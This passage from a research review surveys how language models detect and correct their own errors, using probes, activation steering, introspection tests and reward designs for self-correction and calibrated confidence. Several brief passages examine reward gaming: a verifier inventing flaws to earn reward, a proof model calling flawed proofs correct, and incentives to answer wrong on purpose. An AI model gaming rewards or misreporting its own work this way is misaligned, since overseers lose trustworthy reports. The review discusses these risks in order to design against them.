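A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error for each question, such as 3 + 4 = 6. They put the error at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought and let the model finish. In one example, the error carried through the whole chain, which concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

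On grade-school word problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached a wrong conclusion in the chain of thought but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the chain in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the chain in 43% of cases, and in 20% it gave the right final answer without correcting the chain.

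The models might have memorized the answers, or they might have ignored the chain of thought and solved the problem again from the question. The researchers tested for memorization by writing new, unpublished problems. They tested the second explanation by hiding the question and, separately, by making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery persisted in all three tests. These tests don't prove that the models detected the error, because a model could reach the right answer by redoing the arithmetic from the numbers in its chain of thought.

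Silent recovery was much rarer for errors the models made themselves than for planted ones. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the word problems, and gave a right final answer in only about 11% of those cases. Across four models and two tests, that was the highest recovery rate, and the rate was zero in two cases. This range is close to what Tsui found when models saw their own errors in a user's message.

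Phan and colleagues looked inside the network for the source of silent recovery. They recorded the model's activations while it wrote the final answer to each of 1,000 word problems, once after a planted error from which it recovered and once after its normal reasoning. They call the average difference between the two sets of activations the critique vector. The top tokens they got from translating this vector into the tokens it made more likely included "Wait", "Nope", "however" and Chinese words for "but".

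Adding the vector to the activations made the models better at finding errors in written solutions, by about 5% on one benchmark, and subtracting it made them worse. The vector also affected how often they recovered from planted errors. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on word problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. However, adding the vector sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions as well.

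The effect was much smaller on ordinary problems. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unaltered word problems from 58% to 63%, but the baseline was unusually low, since the model had scored 96% on such problems earlier in the study. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, adding the vector gave the model two more right answers, and subtracting it gave one more.

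## Measurements of the model's internal activations

A model may compute information about its answer that does not appear in its verdict, stated confidence or next attempt. To look for this information, researchers record the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, and try to predict from them whether the answer is right.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe. Researchers collect a model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and record the activations at a chosen token and layer. They then train a small classifier on these recordings and test it on new answers. The language model itself doesn't change. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

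z = w · h + b and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training chooses w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. With two activations, weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, an answer with activations of 1.5 and 1 gets a score of 0.88, and one with activations of 0.5 and 2 gets 0.27. Real probes have far more to work with. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 5,376 activations per token in each layer.

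A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to correctness, but not that the model uses it, because the probe was trained on correctness labels that the model didn't have. Activations also reflect the topic and wording of the question, so the probe may only be detecting which questions are hard, rather than whether a particular answer is correct. It may also rely on patterns that hold for one set of questions and not for others.

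### Reading intermediate answers

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to the chains of thought of six open reasoning models. The models were QwQ-32B and five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each piece and check it against the answer key. The probe predicted whether that answer was correct from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece. Many of the best probes were linear, so this information was easy to extract.

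The table shows AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B when the researchers trained a probe on one set of problems and tested it on another.

| Trained on | Word problems | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between word problems and MATH, a set of competition problems. On logic puzzles, the probes trained on mathematics did little better than guessing, and the one trained on logic reached an AUROC of only 0.67. The paper's summary gives an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.1 for all probes tested on the kind of problem they were trained on, but its tables contain exceptions, including calibration errors of up to 0.14 on AIME.

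Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. The probe trained on MATH had a calibration error of 0.28 on AIME. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right on MATH, compared with about 35% on AIME, so a probe that had learned the higher rate of right answers on MATH would be overconfident on AIME.

Question difficulty could explain part of these results. The MATH test set had 491 problems and 3,380 intermediate answers, about seven per problem. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly repeat their first answer. A probe that detected easy problems would therefore classify many of these answers correctly without evaluating any of them.

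A more surprising result comes from a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict whether the model's next answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe's accuracy was 79% at the answer itself and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the piece of reasoning. Always predicting "right" would score about 77%, so AUROC is a better measure here, and it also rose as the answer approached. The model may be anticipating its success, but the same objection applies, because by the second or third piece it has usually written the same answer already.

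To test whether the models were using this information, the researchers let the probe decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop reasoning on MATH. Stopping it at the first answer with a probe score above 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about 5 points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

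Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information efficiently. However, the probe had learned from more than 6,000 marked answers, which the model had not. The experiment shows that developers with an answer key for training can extract a useful stopping rule from the activations. Probes are also worse at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample, so such a rule will miss more of these.

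### First-order and second-order confidence

If a model's activations contain information about its errors, neuroscientists' theories of confidence in people and animals may help explain where that information comes from. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out two kinds of theory in 2017. In a first-order theory, a single signal produces both a decision and the confidence in it. Under this theory, someone who judges that dots on a screen are drifting left is confident to the extent that the evidence favoured left. They can be unsure, but they can't conclude that they chose wrongly, because the same evidence still favours their choice.

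In a second-order theory, a partly separate process evaluates the decision. It can draw on different information or use the same information differently, so its result can conflict with the decision.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (including Daw) applied this distinction to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). They treat token probabilities as the first-order signal. At temperature 0, these favour whatever the model wrote. A second-order signal would come from processing the finished answer together with the question. They compare the two signals to recall and recognition, since a person who can't remember a name may still know that a suggested name is wrong. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that language models could recognize some facts they couldn't produce.

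### Checking trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues tested the idea mainly on Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they showed the model its verdict and asked it to answer the question again.

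Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, about 82% of the answers it accepted were right, a verifier gain of about 6 points. Its rejections were more informative, because more than 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its first answers.

The researchers then tried to predict which of the wrong answers the model would reject. Token probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while stated confidence reached 0.74. (An appendix gives 0.53 and 0.70 instead.) If the model's verdict only reflected the token probabilities, those probabilities should have predicted it.

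A linear probe did much better than either. It used the activations at the line break right after the answer, at the 30th of the network's 62 layers. Activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so the request for a verdict, which came later in the prompt, could not affect them. The table shows AUROC for the wrong answers, using the figures in the appendix. In the last two rows, the combined outputs include how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no".

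| Predicted outcome | Token probability | Stated confidence | All outputs combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rejects its wrong answer | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Model changes its wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Changed answer is right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The figure of 0.96 reflects how well this probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often mistaken. It means that the verdict was largely settled before the model read the request for it, not that the activations identify 96% of errors. Across all the questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

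Stated confidence was no better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* is consistent with this result. In the new study, stated confidence was better than token probability at predicting another judgment by the same model.

### How far the result supports a second-order signal

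The experiment is evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the model bases its verdict on the average token probability, but it doesn't rule out more complicated first-order accounts. The average leaves out the probabilities of the answers the model didn't choose, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that even replacing the average with a sum could change how well token probabilities predict correctness. Picking the most likely token at each step can also miss the most likely complete answer, so a model could come to favour a different answer without a separate evaluation. That should happen less often with answers of one to three tokens, which most of these were.

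Kumaran and colleagues also considered whether the probe was detecting difficult questions. They estimated how reliably the model could answer each question by sampling 20 responses to it, then trained a second probe to predict this estimate. The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, which the researchers take as evidence that the probes measure different things. This is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can also give correlated scores if the activations along their directions are correlated.

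A better test added the probe's estimate of the language model's knowledge to a statistical model that already included the language model's stated confidence, verdict and token probability. This raised the AUROC for predicting a changed answer from 0.92 to 0.96. A classifier that used only the words and length of the question and answer had an AUROC of 0.56 for predicting the verdict, so obvious features of the text don't explain the result either.

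The researchers also asked Gemma to judge wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set of questions. But its own wrong answers all came from questions it had failed. GPT-4o's came from the whole set, most of which Gemma could answer, and a wrong answer is much easier to reject when the model knows the right one.

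### Predicting which revisions will succeed

In the last step, the model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of the new answers were right, whether the model had rejected or accepted the original. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that random resampling can't explain the gain, because the model always answered at temperature 0. But the first prompt forbade any reasoning, while the second answers were often long and included reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Kamoi and colleagues would call this an unfair comparison. The 3.7-point gain is also less certain because GPT-4o marked both sets of answers, and its marks agreed with a simple text match on 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second.

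None of the model's outputs predicted which changed answers would be right. The probe did slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.61 on 856 changed answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, the probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the model's outputs. The researchers read this as a sign that the activations encode whether the model knows enough to fix an error, though any such signal is weak.

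### Changing the activations

Only an intervention can show that the information a probe detects affects the model's verdict. For 1,000 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent the answer at the network's input with averages from other questions. The model could then no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. They next restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time, and let the rest of the computation continue.

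The model's sensitivity, measured as d′, was 1.17 with the normal prompt. A d′ of 0 means the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and d′ rises as the two rates move apart.

| Activations restored at | Layer with the best recovery | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Either of two later tokens | None | No recovery |
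| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity, so those activations are enough to produce a fairly good verdict. Probes could also read the verdict from the activations at the two later tokens, but restoring those activations had no effect on the verdict, which illustrates the limits of probing.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers left the prompt intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average. Replacing them at the line break made no difference, so the model doesn't need that position. Replacing them at the answer's last token did severe damage up to the middle layers. At layer 27, where this effect was starting to weaken, d′ was 0.82 after replacing the activations at the last token alone and 0.31 after replacing them at both positions. The two positions seem to carry some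 of the same information, so the model can use one when the other is missing.

It is less clear what information the line break carries. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, separate from the answer itself. But the line break can also carry a copy of the answer, and restoring that copy would let later layers repeat the evaluation. The probe's success at predicting the verdict favours the researchers' interpretation, but the intervention can't rule out the other one.

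### Reading another model's activations

Another model might evaluate a model's finished answers as well as the model itself does. Ashuach and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B have privileged knowledge, meaning information about their own correctness that an outside observer of the same question lacks. For each model tested, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of the other two models and of a model that turns text into numerical representations. Each probe used activations from the question alone to predict whether the tested model would answer correctly.

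On the full test sets, the probes trained on other models' activations did about as well as those trained on a model's own. Only Gemma kept a small advantage on factual questions, and its activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models. Gemma's advantage may come from representing questions better in general.

When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe of a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the outside probe on factual questions, but none in mathematics. The 5% is the share of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1 that the model's own probe closed, so the gain in AUROC was less than 0.05. In a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, the gain for the three small models was only 0.015 to 0.034. The published figures imply that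 the small models' own probes had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full sets, so most of what these probes detected was something that models have in common.

The comparison also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. A probe trained on Gemma's activations may learn to predict Llama's success partly from signs that Gemma knows the answer. These signs help on most questions, because the models usually agree, but they give the wrong prediction on the disputed questions, where Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. The advantage of using Llama's own activations is still evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but some of that advantage may come from misleading information in Gemma's activations rather than useful information in Llama's.

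The difference between facts and mathematics plausibly arises because which facts a model remembers depends partly on the details of its training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem's structure, which is available to any model. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, where earlier research had located factual recall. The evidence on mathematics is weaker for word problems, where each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 questions.

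These results don't contradict the findings on Gemma 3. The probes in the three studies read different moments and predict different things.

| Study | What the probe reads | What it predicts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashuach and colleagues | The question, before any answer | Whether the model will be right | Small advantage over other models on facts, none in mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | The end of each intermediate answer | Whether that answer is right | AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter model |
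| Kumaran and colleagues | The line break after the final answer | Whether the model will call it right | AUROC of 0.96 for wrong answers |

A probe applied when the model has read only the question can't detect errors in the answer, because the model hasn't written one yet. A model could have no privileged knowledge of whether it will solve a problem and still notice an error afterwards. That ability still needs to be compared with a second model's ability to detect errors in the same finished answer. Tan and colleagues came close to this comparison with a probe on a second model that had read the first model's answer. The probe made self-consistent errors easier to detect, so for those errors the second model's activations contained information that the first model's probe lacked.

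*Generalized Correctness Models*, by Xiao and colleagues, also supports the case for outside observers. It describes predictors that judged another model's correctness about as well as their own, after learning from records of which questions that model had answered correctly, without its activations. Ashuach and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that a model's activations look the same when it recalls a false association as when it recalls a true one. If that holds widely, no probe could catch such errors from the activations alone.

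### Whether models can introspect

The evidence on correctness is part of a wider dispute about whether language models can observe their own internal states. Singh and colleagues count a model's report as introspection only if it meets two conditions. It must involve privileged access, which rules out reports that anyone could recover from the input alone. It must also come from a second-order computation, in which some of the model's activations represent facts about its other activations.

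A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be very reliable, and it would have privileged access to its activations, but nothing in it would represent its own states.

Their second condition is stricter than what Kumaran and colleagues tested, because an evaluation can be partly independent of the process that produced an answer and still assess the answer rather than the model. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts on its own answers also predicted Gemma's verdicts on clearly wrong answers from GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.84. The evaluation therefore seems to work much the same way whoever wrote the answer, as recognition would.

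Some of the best-known evidence for introspection comes from a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. He added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". They sometimes reported one, but seldom did so when he had added nothing. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards the concept, for instance by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept.

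Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often detect real injections into their activations, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. Given a choice between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't claim that models are incapable of it.

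Other tests of privileged access were also negative, including Song and colleagues' test on sampling temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their activations, rather than whether they can report them. Four open models repeated one sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activations, with only small and inconsistent effects.

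### Predicting a model's behaviour

The strongest recent result on the other side concerns explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measure the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

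gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. Some of this advantage may come from the hidden chain of thought, which a model can use when explaining its answer. Gemma 3 doesn't have one and still showed an advantage, though the smallest. But about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong guess.

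Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage with a different test. They collected odd model behaviours and edited the prompts to check what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, training each separately on data about itself and on data about the other. The two models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true of Llama's.

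The same study casts doubt on how much information current tools can extract from activations. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of active concepts, and asked it to predict the effects of the edits. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than when it read the conversation alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

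The two studies gave the outside model very different amounts of information. In Mayne and colleagues' study, it saw one question and one answer and had to guess the reasons behind them. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, it had trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour. A model may therefore have an advantage over an outside model that disappears once the outside model has trained on its behaviour. The difference in results could also come from the models, since the training experiment used only two small ones.

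Even the positive result does not meet the stricter definition of introspection. A model explains its answer using the same weights that produced it, so it will tend to mention the considerations that influence its answer without observing any of its internal states. Both studies also concern what a model will do, and a model can predict its own answer perfectly without being able to judge whether that answer is right.

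## Attempts to train better self-assessment

A model's activations can contain information about its errors that isn't reflected in its verdicts or stated confidence. Researchers have tried to train models to use this information by rewarding successful corrections, accurate verdicts and honest confidence. When scores improve, the model may have learned to detect errors, or only which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Experiments in which the model chooses between answers to the same question help distinguish these possibilities.

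### Learning to correct an answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after being prompted to correct any errors.

The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate examples of good corrections. The researchers tried this in two ways. One used real cases in which the model had corrected its own wrong answer. The other paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as though the second had corrected the first. They also tried adding examples where both answers were right, to teach the model to leave good answers alone. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

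| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Real corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Real corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
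| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the artificial pairs used for training contained the untrained model's mistakes, so as training continued, the model became better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the trained models often learned to make few or no changes.

Reinforcement learning solves the first problem, because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it doesn't solve the second. On the training problems, a model can earn as much reward by giving its best answer and repeating it as by correcting itself, and repeating is easier to learn. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not increase.

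SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the untrained model. It can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to change it. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

where each reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. With α = 2, a model earns 2 in total for two right answers, 3 for correcting a wrong answer and −1 for spoiling a right one. On these numbers, a model could profit from getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There was no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with the bonus and without it.

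After this training, the model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, compared with 11.2 points less accurate before. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. Part of the improvement may be that the model became less influenced by the prompt, which suggested that the solution might contain an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the untrained model's second attempt was only 1.0 point less accurate than its first.

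The remaining gain is still useful. Given 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over all of them was 7.4 points more accurate than a single answer. With SCoRe, using 16 for first attempts and 16 for corrections raised the gain to 10.5 points. Many earlier studies of self-correction did not compare it with voting over the same number of solutions.

### Learning when to give way

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested whether a model that revises its own answers well also judges objections from others well. They applied SCoRe to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then gave the models counterarguments to their answers on 327 questions. The counterarguments came from 17 sources, including frontier models and the model being tested.

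SCoRe improved the models' first answers but not their handling of counterarguments. The researchers measured this handling by multiplying the odds that a model keeps a right answer when the challenger is wrong by the odds that it gives way when the challenger is right. A model whose responses don't depend on who is right scores 1. Before SCoRe, Qwen kept 53.3% of its right answers (odds of 1.14) and gave way to 84.1% of right challengers (odds of 5.29), for a score of 6.0. After SCoRe, Qwen still scored 6.0, and Gemma's score fell from 4.6 to 3.7.

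Abbasloo and Cheng propose Self-Disagreement, a method in which the model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context without knowing whether the answer is right. It then judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. The model earns reward for correct answers and correct judgments, which are checked automatically against an answer key. It loses reward if it abandons a correct answer or rejects a correct objection.

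| Model | Keeps its right answer | Gives way to a right challenger | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

Much of the change is that the trained models revise their answers less often. They keep far more right answers, but they also reject nearly half of the right objections. Revising less often would not by itself raise the product of the odds, so the models also became better at telling good objections from bad ones. In a further test with fixed answers and objections, untrained Gemma, biased towards its first answer, changed its answer as rarely as the trained version. The trained version still ended with 4.4 to 7.5 points more right answers, depending on who wrote the objections.

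The content of the practice objections also mattered. On nine public benchmarks, Self-Disagreement raised Qwen's accuracy after a challenge by 5.9 points. Training against objections unrelated to the answer raised it by 2.7 points. Training against objections written by a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raised it by 5.1 points, no more than training against Qwen's own objections.

### Learning to mark solutions

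*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of training on the same mathematics problems. One rewards models only for correct solutions, and the other only for correct verdicts on their own solutions. The table shows how often models trained each way correctly judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

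| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest one learned almost as much about checking from solving problems as it did from practicing checking.

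Training the models to check solutions also taught them to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six mathematics tests after training only on checking, compared with 38.9% after training on solving. The checking-only model's solutions were also about a quarter as long. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the highest average, 40.3%.

These verdicts could partly be guesses about how hard each problem is. Each training batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, but the researchers deliberately drew them from many different problems, so a model could earn some reward by recognizing the problems it usually fails. To test whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned more than this, they had it vote among its own solutions, with and without its verdicts as added evidence. If the verdicts depended only on the problem, they couldn't change which answer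 won.

After the model was trained on verdicts, adding its verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on olympiad problems. Adding the untrained model's verdicts changed these scores by 0.2 points or less and lowered accuracy on a third test, Minerva, by 3.6 points. The training therefore seems to have given the model some ability to distinguish between solutions to the same problem, but the effect on accuracy is small.

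### Checking the checker

A final answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong, and a proof may have no final answer to check against a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a much larger model, the verifier, to judge whole proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to describe the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score, with a higher reward the closer its prediction was to that score.

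With this reward, the verifier could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still get the maximum if it predicted the right score. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's score predictions stayed equally accurate. However, because the verifier was trained on these ratings, part of the rise could come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

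The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. At first, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. The researchers had it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and used this reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for also scoring it 0 and describing the flaws correctly, and no reward for claiming the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1. The model is therefore rewarded more for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but much more for finding and fixing the flaw before finishing.

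As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the marking by running the verifier many times on each proof and using several meta-checks to test each flaw it reported. A proof received a low score only if enough of these reports were confirmed, and a perfect score only if no run found a genuine flaw. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

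The researchers had the finished model make 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and rate its own proofs. The proofs it rated highest scored well above the average attempt when graded by DeepSeek's own verifier. The model had started as a copy of that verifier, so the two may miss the same errors.

Human experts graded the contest results, which avoids this problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. To get these results, it wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until one passed every check or it reached 16 rounds. On problems it failed to solve fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is strong evidence that training can produce useful self-verification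 in mathematics, although the checks relied on what the model had learned from experts' marks during training.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training for reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a solution the model has good reason to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR that also has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

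reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on questions of a certain kind. If it always gives a confidence of 0.9, its loss is 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it gives 0.7, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it gives 0.5, the average loss is 0.25. In general, when the true chance of being right is p and the model's stated confidence is q, the average loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

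A model could avoid the squared penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, but its total reward would then be 0. An honest model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. For any probability p of being right, the average is p², so the model always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score that forecasters often use lacks this property. If it replaced the squared term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the model would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence.

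Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, with eight paragraphs for each question. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. The table also gives averages for six other sets of questions that they did not use in training.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
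| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other questions, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other questions, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other questions, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained with the ordinary reward only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

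Calibration improved far more than discrimination. Even on HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 was slightly below the 0.72 that the researchers got from the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model's answers. Some of the discrimination may also come from noticing that a paragraph is missing, which any careful reader could do. On the other sets of questions, RLCR had a higher AUROC than token probabilities, which scored 0.60, but its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

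Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. This suggests that the model learned more than how difficult each question was, because confidence based only on the question would have given every answer equal weight. But on unfamiliar topics, the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%, so it was still overconfident.

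### Matching confidence to consistency

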